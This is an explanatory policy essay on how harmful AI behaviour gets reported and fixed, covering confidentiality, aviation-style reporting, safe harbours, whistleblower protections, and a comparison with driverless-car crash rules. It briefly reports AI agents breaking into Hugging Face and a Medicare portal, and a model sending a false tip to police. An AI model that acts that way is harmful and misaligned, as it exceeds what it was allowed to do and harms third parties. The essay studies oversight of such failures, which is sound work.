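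Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An account of how an agent got past a company's controls could help attackers until other companies have fixed the same weakness. Trade secrets are usually a weaker reason, because a warning to deployers rarely needs to explain how the developer trained the model.

Even if a report is exempt from records requests, a family that sues the developer can demand the developer's copy through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. But parents who think the wrong dose was a one-off error may never call a lawyer. Secrecy therefore protects a developer partly by keeping injured people from learning that the same failure harmed others.

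The delay also causes new injuries. At the rates assumed earlier for the thousand pharmacies, a month's delay would mean 300 more dangerous answers and six more injured children.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check officials' decisions. Critics could dispute Cal OES's decision on the Hugging Face attack only because the attack was already public and METR had published its findings. If OpenAI had reported the attack in confidence and Cal OES had dismissed it, nobody else would have known about the decision.

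### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

People who want confidential reporting for AI most often point to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of an accident. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

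The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power over them. The FAA still pays for it. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details.
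2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the sender with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can deal with it.
3. They remove the sender's name and other identifying details. They return the part of the form that carries the name, stamped with the date, and the sender keeps it as proof of having reported.
4. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a database that anyone can search.

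Federal regulations forbid the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA forwards reports about them, with the names attached, to the responsible authorities.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller. In that case it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets the conditions in its Advisory Circular 00-46:

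- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. But the number of reports about a hazard gives only a minimum for how common it is, because people choose whether to report and NASA doesn't verify most accounts. Pilots also gain most from reporting when they have broken a rule and think somebody noticed, so those events are overrepresented. A surge of reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that people have begun to talk about it.

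### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an AI version of ASRS. Companies, researchers and members of the public could voluntarily report to a hub, and could choose to reveal their identity only to its staff. NIST would take NASA's role because it sets standards and does not punish companies. Contributors would get fuller or faster access to the data than others. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

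NIST fits the role of neutral recipient fairly well. But while NASA removes names before the FAA sees a report, Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC, with unspecified steps to minimise retribution. Without a fixed rule like the one that binds the FAA, a developer's lawyer would probably assume that a prosecutor could see anything sent to the hub.

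The federal reporting process that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force has even less separation, because the chairman of the FTC sits on the same body. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a Shorouk News article relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that the chairman attended the body's November 12 meeting and that the FTC had begun preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety.

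The small number of AI developers is a harder problem to fix than the choice of recipient. An anonymous account of a near miss could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. ASRS also usually names the type of aircraft but removes the name of the airline, so a Boeing 737 pilot can learn from another crew's trouble without learning which airline was involved. The AI equivalent of the aircraft type is the model, and naming a closed model identifies the company.

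Aviation also has more witnesses. When a plane flies at the wrong altitude, both pilots and a controller may know, and each has a reason to report before someone else does. If a developer's monitoring detects a harmful behaviour, the only people who know may be colleagues who answer to the same management. The cases of 2026 fit this difference, since developers generally disclosed failures soonest when someone outside already knew about them.

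The comparison works better for reports from deployers. Thousands of competing businesses use shared models, and many could encounter the same flaw. A hub could remove a pharmacy's name and keep the model's name, much as ASRS does with an airline and its aircraft. That would protect the pharmacy from embarrassment and still warn its competitors about the model. Removing deployers' names would not help with the break-ins of 2026, though, because the agents were mostly in the developers' own tests.

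Aviation is also much less secretive than ASRS alone suggests. ASRS collects confidential reports of near misses, but the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings with the airline's name. AI has no equivalent investigator. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that voluntary company reports have proven insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. Copying only aviation's confidential reporting would leave out the investigations that let the public check the system.

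### The White House's unpublished framework

One dispute over confidentiality in 2026 concerns the government's own rules for AI. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary arrangement for reviewing advanced models. On August 4, the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration didn't plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor reported that the arrangement calls for developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

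Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that companies at the meeting had seen and marked up a draft, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final document, so they had to work from memory. The framework contained no process for telling the public about real-world incidents caused by models before release, like the one at Hugging Face. Hours after the meeting, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, according to Semafor.

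Companies also didn't know exactly which models the framework covered. One source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling the industry "you know what I mean". This may be partly because the official test is secret. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a classified benchmark of hacking ability that determines which models count as "covered frontier models".

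The criticism came from opposite political directions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, senior fellow Aya Ibrahim says the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good because the government's evaluations are also secret.

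The White House didn't give Semafor its reasons, so the fullest defence of the secrecy comes from a Semafor columnist. He concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, but thinks the critics overestimate what the government is hiding. He argues that researchers don't yet know how to certify a model as safe, so "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He sees the framework's practical use as giving the government early notice of what new models can do, and thinks officials would want to keep information about offensive hacking private anyway.

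The argument about hacking is a good reason to classify the test questions and results, because publishing them could show an attacker which model to use or help a developer tune its model to pass. It's a poor reason to withhold the procedure, including which companies must take part, whom they should contact and what happens if a model does badly. Publishing the document would also do little harm if it contains very little information.

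The columnist compares AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of study and regulation. But that learning wasn't confidential in the United States, where the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the government to investigate accidents and "make public" their causes.

### Should a report protect the company that files it?

Companies can already share some safety information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the agreement doesn't protect them from regulators or harmed customers. A safe harbour would give developers some protection in exchange for a report, and is separate from the legal protection that outside testers want.

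In November, the Super Intelligence Force sought to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, but accounts differ on whom it meant to help. Shorouk News, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that the Force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The official thought the agencies' old standards might be discouraging companies from sharing information. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) describes relief for companies whose defences fail under an AI-driven attack. CNA mentions plans to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

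After the July attack, Geller's version would have helped Hugging Face, the victim, while Bloomberg's might also have helped OpenAI, the developer. In October, Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, had said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. That statement is consistent with excusing the victim but much harder to reconcile with excusing the developer.

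Leniency from federal agencies would also protect a developer only partly. It wouldn't stop a state from suing, as California has sued OpenAI, or a customer from claiming damages. An agency could change its mind after 12 months.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would limit the government's response in another way. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Among federal agencies, only Commerce could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Because Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June, companies might report more readily under such a rule. The rule would not reduce anyone's ability to sue over harm from a model, but it would prevent other agencies from acting quickly on what they learned.

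The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a US law, offers a workable rule for lawsuits. It keeps the required report, and any document written solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery, but everything else the company holds remains available. In the case of the dosing error, the same rule would protect the developer's letter to officials, while the family could still obtain the chat log, the test results and the engineers' messages. The developer could then write a frank report without depriving the family of any existing evidence.

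A safe harbour from fines needs conditions. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is for companies, is a better model for developers than ASRS. Under the program, an airline can usually avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it notifies the FAA promptly after finding the problem and before the agency learns of it elsewhere. The airline must also stop the violation at once and carry out a lasting fix.

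OpenAI would probably have failed these conditions in two incidents in 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face told law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In the Australian Medicare portal incident, OpenAI waited about a month after detecting the breach to report it.

Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police is harder to judge. According to Hoefer, its model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Anthropic could argue that it acted promptly once it knew, but the police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed. If a safe harbour measures delay only from detection, companies can benefit from poor monitoring, so it should also require adequate monitoring.

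Requiring a lasting fix is a problem for diffuse behaviours such as the dosing error. Developers would have no incentive to report the flaws that are hardest to remove if the rule demanded a complete fix. But if it accepted any repair, a company could add one line to its system instructions and claim protection. The rule could reasonably require a measured reduction in the behaviour, a warning to every deployer and regular figures on how often it still occurs.

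Protection should also be limited to the conduct that the company reported. Suppose the developer reports the dosing flaw in June, does nothing more, and a child is hurt in September. The June letter might stay out of court, but the company shouldn't be able to cite it as proof that it did its duty. The family should be able to use the company's internal records from June to show that it knew about the flaw three months before the injury.

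## What protects an employee who reports?

A family that sues over the dosing error may eventually obtain records showing that the developer's engineers knew about the flaw months before the injury. One of those engineers could have spoken up earlier, but she might have lost her job for it.

Staff are especially important witnesses to behaviour that is spread across many users. They see test results before a release, can often search conversations from many deployers at once, and hear how managers weigh a problem against a launch date. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off before the company released the update that made it flattering. On-call staff saw an alert about the company's agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company could have reported either warning sign.

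Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a harmful model may not break any law. Suppose an engineer finds that a model her company has released encourages self-harm in one of every 200,000 conversations, whichever product it runs in. At 4 million conversations a month, that is about 20 cases. Her managers decide the rate is too low to justify retraining. She believes people will get hurt, but she can't name a rule anyone has broken.

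### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking shares worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

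In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity" (quoted by LawAI), while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

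The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They wanted an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Lawmakers have since made the most progress on anonymous reporting and the least on protecting staff who go public.

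### California's two protections

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee of a frontier developer who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether a model will help with biological weapons would clearly qualify, but an engineer who works on the model's tone or on customer complaints might not.

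The employee doesn't need proof, only reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's rules for developers, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident or by not following its own safety framework.

The Labor Code gives "catastrophic risk" almost the same narrow meaning as the rules on incident reports do, but its definition covers any general-purpose model, including those below the computing threshold. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from one of her company's smaller models.

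Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, deployers and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the developers' own incident reports. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and section 1107.1 would not have protected him if he had.

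Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, so it needs a system that can message someone it can't identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. The California Legislature did not set a deadline for finishing the investigation or require the developer to fix the problem.

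An anonymous report may not stay anonymous for long in a small team. If only five people ran the test that found the behaviour, a manager who reads the rate in the report can narrow the source to those five. Passing a report to officials creates a further risk. The Attorney General may send employees' reports to the same offices as developers' incident reports and must weigh the same risks first, but those risks don't include the loss of the employee's confidentiality. The Attorney General must protect that confidentiality in the annual summary of these reports, which begins in January 2027.

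An employee whose name comes out has to rely on the rules against retaliation, and how well those rules protect them depends heavily on who has to prove what. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

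In a dispute like that under section 1107.1, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer with good records of an unrelated offence could still win. The section would apply only if the executive's concerns had involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

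The employee can ask a court for temporary relief before the case ends, such as an order to give her the job back. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rule, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her lawyers' fees. SB 53's fines don't apply to retaliation, so the cost to the developer depends mostly on what a court awards.

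The other protection, section 1102.5, is older and applies in every industry. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any California-based employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of state or federal law. The employee can report to any government or law enforcement agency, which would include Cal OES, or to a supervisor or a colleague able to investigate. A developer's receptionist could use it to report a breach of SB 53. But she would have to point to a law, a limitation that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about.

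### An anonymous inbox in Brussels

The European Union's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel on November 24, 2025. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the world's first specifically for AI. AIWI supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. It also gave the AI Office limited advice on the channel's policies, so its favourable account isn't entirely independent.

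Anyone who has learned something relevant through work can use the channel, including contractors and suppliers, and they don't have to be in the EU. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act by companies that provide AI models. The AI Office also welcomes information on other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", a much wider invitation than California's. A report goes through these steps:

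1. The reporter writes through an online platform without giving a name. The platform lets both sides send messages, so the AI Office can ask questions without knowing who is answering.
2. One of three designated staff members receives the report. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven days.
3. The staff investigate, or refer the reporter to a national authority if the case falls outside the AI Office's remit. They need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties.
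4. The AI Office tells the reporter the result, normally within three months and at most within six.

The two-way inbox removes much of the usual trade-off between staying anonymous and being useful. An engineer who reports a behaviour that appears once in 200,000 conversations could later explain, without giving her name, how she counted the cases and which versions she tested. AIWI cautions that it can't verify that these protections work in practice and that the AI Office hasn't yet shown it can enforce the rules.

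A separate law, the EU Whistleblower Directive, protects employees who report from retaliation, and each member state has to write it into its own legislation. Writing before August 2026, AIWI gave that month as the start of the directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act, as did Kodama and Chen. AIWI argued that some reports already qualified, because the directive covers product safety law and the AI Act is arguably a product safety law. The protection applies to people whose contracts are governed by EU law and who have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and might reveal a breach.

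The directive is stronger than section 1107.1 in two ways. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when she has already reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or when she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

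### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal law written for people who report dangers from AI. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and not only at companies that train models, so a pharmacy chain's employee might qualify. However, the bill's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, and a lawyer could argue that this exclusion covers a shop's chat assistant.

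The bill covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and reports of an "AI violation". A violation can be a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or involve a minimum number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature and note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades.

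A whistleblower could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague able to deal with the problem. If her employer punished her, she would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

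AIWI supports the bill but wants changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable law requires. An employer could point to even a superficial response and claim that the bill didn't apply.

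This criticism is especially serious for diffuse behaviours, because a developer can almost always make some change, such as adding one line to the model's system instructions, and call it an appropriate response. A jury would then have to judge whether the repair was good enough, which engineers themselves often can't settle. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would let the engineer rely on the danger alone.

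They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, since states have legislated faster than Congress. As it stands, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection on that ground.

Another gap concerns researchers at outside organisations that test models for developers. They can see whether a developer has published only flattering results, but they are not its employees. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal to protect staff who report fraud at publicly traded companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act were dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

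The bill may also leave some of an employee's financial losses uncovered. Under the bill, an engineer earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay, twice her lost salary, plus interest. If she also lost $2 million in shares she had not yet fully earned, the court might or might not compensate her for them, because earlier cases conflict. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover shares explicitly and to allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. They also want it to protect foreign staff from retaliation through their visas, and to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

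The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in support, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

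Its best chance this year may be the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they leave the amendment out, supporters will probably have to start again in January.

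### What developers promise their staff

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. This second promise came closer to what the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for, because it covered public statements. But the anonymous channel was for breaches of the policy, so it might not cover harmful behaviour that the policy didn't mention.

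The EU's Code of Practice now requires companies that signed its safety chapter to at least tell their workers about their whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find. Kodama and Chen quote the Code's suggestion of putting the policy on the company's website, but a company could probably comply with a page that only its staff can read. Outsiders then couldn't compare the policy with a competitor's. Meta didn't sign the Code, so it hasn't made these promises.

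Signatories also promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information from their work about a model's systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The Code counts dismissal, negative evaluations and legal action as retaliation. Its wording isn't limited to employees or to people in Europe, so it could cover a contractor in Texas who writes to the AI Office. But signatories make this promise to help show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act, and the Code itself gives the contractor no claim she could take to court. She would probably have to ask the AI Office to act on a breach.

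### The engineer whose managers won't act

The protection available to the engineer who found the self-harm problem depends on where she works and on what kind of contract she has.

| Law | Employee in the jurisdiction | Independent contractor there | Staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Probably not | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the behaviour breaks a law | Generally no | No |
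| New York's whistleblower law | Probably | Probably | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if she reasonably believes that it breaches the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | No, but they can use the AI Office's inbox |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Probably | Probably | Unclear outside the United States |

Section 1107.1 does not protect her for reporting the behaviour, even if assessing risk is her job, because the behaviour, like harmful flattery, falls outside California's definition of a catastrophic risk. She could instead look for a breach of SB 53. If her company's published safety framework promised to act on this kind of behaviour, its refusal to act might count as a breach.

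Section 1102.5 gives her a better chance of protection because she can report a violation of any law. California's SB 243, for instance, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content. She could report a companion app that uses the model without such a protocol. The app's operator may be a deployer and not her employer, but section 1102.5 refers to "a violation of state or federal statute" without saying that the employer must have committed it. She could also report her company for deceiving customers if it had advertised the model as safe for vulnerable people. Neither law would help if the model ran only in a bank's help desk and the company had made no promises about it.

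In New York, the employee wouldn't need to identify a broken law to be protected. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends the state's approach as a model because it protects reports of dangers to public health and safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe most other states' laws as protecting only reports of lawbreaking. New York's law also covers independent contractors. The employer could still argue that a failure in one of 200,000 conversations isn't a "substantial and specific" danger. She could answer that this rate means about 240 conversations a year in which the model encourages someone to hurt themselves. That answer requires access to the pooled traffic, so a deployer's employee who had seen only one such conversation would have a much weaker case.

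An engineer at the developer's Dublin office could rely on the EU directive. Managers who knowingly leave such a behaviour in place may be breaching the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. The suspected breach is even clearer if a user has gone to hospital after one of these conversations and the company hasn't reported it. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds for her suspicion, so she would keep her protection even if the AI Office later decided that the company had complied.

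Her colleague in San Francisco could send the same evidence to the same inbox but would have no EU protection if the company found out. AIWI notes that US staff may sometimes qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. They would have to follow a separate procedure, and a rare harmful reply will seldom matter enough to shareholders to qualify.

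The federal bill fits her case well, because managers who do nothing have failed to respond to the danger. It would protect a contractor on the same terms. It doesn't mention staff who work abroad, and American courts generally assume a federal law applies only within the country unless Congress says otherwise. A researcher at an outside testing company who found the same behaviour would have no claim against the developer.

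AIWI and Kodama and Chen both advise staff to talk to a lawyer before they report, and the engineer's case shows why. In California, she could be protected if she sent the 20 conversations a month to the Attorney General as evidence of deceptive advertising, but not if she sent them to a newspaper or to the deployers whose customers are at risk.

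## How would one report lead to a fix for every user?

An engineer who sends her evidence to the right office may keep her job without the model being fixed. For users to benefit, someone has to take the report through seven stages: receiving it, triaging it, matching it with similar reports, requesting the developer's own data, notifying deployers and other developers, repairing the model, and checking that the behaviour has become rarer. Various organisations can do some of this today, but none is responsible for taking a report about a diffuse behaviour through all seven stages.

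For example, the pharmacy that reported on children's medicines found three adult doses in 9,000 conversations from after the June update and none in 9,000 from before it.

### From one pharmacy to every user

Receiving the report is the easiest stage. The pharmacy can write to the developer, use FLARE-AI to send its report to several organisations at once, or submit it to a public database, but it can't be sure that anyone will investigate. Such reports are still needed alongside automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. It adds that some diffuse harms may be discovered only if the people affected report them.

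The next step is triage, which means deciding how urgent the report is and who should handle it. The pharmacy saw three wrong doses in 9,000 conversations. If all the pharmacies using the model have 30,000 such conversations a day between them, the same rate produces ten wrong doses a day. Whoever does the triage therefore needs to know how widely the model is used, which the pharmacy doesn't know. The developer has a much better idea, but it usually grades reports against criteria it doesn't publish. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way to classify AI incidents and no widely used system for collecting near misses.

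A matching report might come from a nursing app in another country and describe the fault in different words. A developer can compare the reports in its own inbox, and public databases can group theirs, but the databases don't have access to the developer's inbox. There is also no agreed way to count the harm one model causes across many separate deployments, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. For a diffuse behaviour, the most useful approach is to keep one file per flaw with a running count of cases.

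Duplicate reports belong in that file too. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper describes how US aviation officials collect reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated other people's. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent databases so that officials can check companies' reports against them.

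Matching can strengthen a suspicion, but only the developer has enough traffic to measure the rate. For each recent version of the model, officials would need to know only how many questions about children's medicines left out the child's weight and how many of the replies gave an adult dose, and to see a sample of both good and bad replies. The AI Office can demand this data from developers of the largest models. In the United States, a state attorney general could use a subpoena, but NIST can only ask. The developer may have deleted the conversations, or never stored them because a customer's contract forbade it.

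Deployers should hear about the flaw before the repair is ready, so that they can work around it. The developer can email its API customers, though it may not know who buys the model through a cloud company. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn deployers, and incident reports under Article 55 of the EU AI Act go to officials. The six developers in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot could warn one another under their agreement, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use it unclear. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

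Only the developer can repair a closed model, though each deployer can add its own instruction or filter in the meantime. If the weights are public, every deployer has to replace or adjust its own copy. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a repair, so repairs in California depend mostly on the developer's goodwill and fear of lawsuits.

Checking that a repair worked takes many answers. Suppose the model gave a dangerous answer to one in 20,000 dosing questions before the repair. It would take about 60,000 safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. A pharmacy with 200 dosing questions a day would need 300 days to collect that many, but a thousand such pharmacies would collect them in about seven hours. So only the developer can check quickly, and it has a strong interest in finding that the repair worked. An outsider could repeat the count on a sample, but nobody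 has that job. The sample would have to come from the products where the fault appeared, because general questions can miss faults that remain after a repair.

### A fleet that runs on one program

Most of these stages already exist in some form for self-driving cars. One driving program controls a whole fleet, so a fault in it can recur in every car. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect June 16, 2025.

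The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, including carmakers, software makers and operators of driverless cars. It covers systems that do all the driving and systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report a serious enough crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Crash | Deadline |
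|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates | 5 days after the company hears of it |
| A vehicle needs towing, and the system was one that does all the driving | 5 days after the company hears of it |
| A less serious crash of a car that drives itself, with more than $1,000 in property damage or, in some cases, less | The 15th of the following month |

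A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be liable for up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Several of these rules would suit a shared model. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. SB 53 doesn't define when a developer has "discovered" an incident. The crash rules also cover prototypes, so a company can't argue that its program was still under test. When two companies are responsible for the same car, one report is enough unless the other company knows something materially different. NHTSA encourages the second company to quote the first report's number, which makes the reports easier to match.

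Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA intends to publish the rest. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the written account can be valuable to researchers and the public. For a shared model, the version would be the worst detail to hide, because a deployer needs it to tell whether a warning applies to its product.

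A company can also leave the most important fact out of a report. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged them about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video the next day, but neither of its first two written reports mentioned the dragging. The first report that did was dated November 3.

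Cruise suspended its driverless cars nationwide after California regulators said they were a danger to the public. A month after a crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). In a software recall, the company can notify NHTSA of the safety defect and send a corrected program to every car without bringing the cars to a garage. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.

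The other terms of that agreement are more useful as a model for checking a repair. For two years, which NHTSA could extend to three, Cruise had to report every 90 days on how many miles its cars had driven in each postal area, every software update likely to affect their driving, and their known traffic violations. It also had to report the measurements it used to judge safety, with the thresholds for each. With those figures, an official could compare the rate of violations before and after each update. But General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, so there was little time to see whether the arrangement worked.

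A later recall shows why outsiders need to be able to check a repair. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said its bus cameras had recorded more violations after Waymo updated the software, so the district could see that the problem persisted without needing Waymo's data.

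Few people are well placed to notice a chatbot's failures. A self-driving car that passes a stopped school bus breaks a clear rule in public, whereas a wrong dose from a chatbot looks like any other reply and may do its harm at home. Driving failures can also be counted per mile, but a rate per conversation is much less informative because the total mixes requests for poems with questions about painkillers. A car operator can install one version of the software in every car and replay a recorded scene in simulation to see whether the new version brakes. A general-purpose model, however, runs behind thousands of different instructions and filters, and a repair that works in one product may fail in another or damage an unrelated ability.

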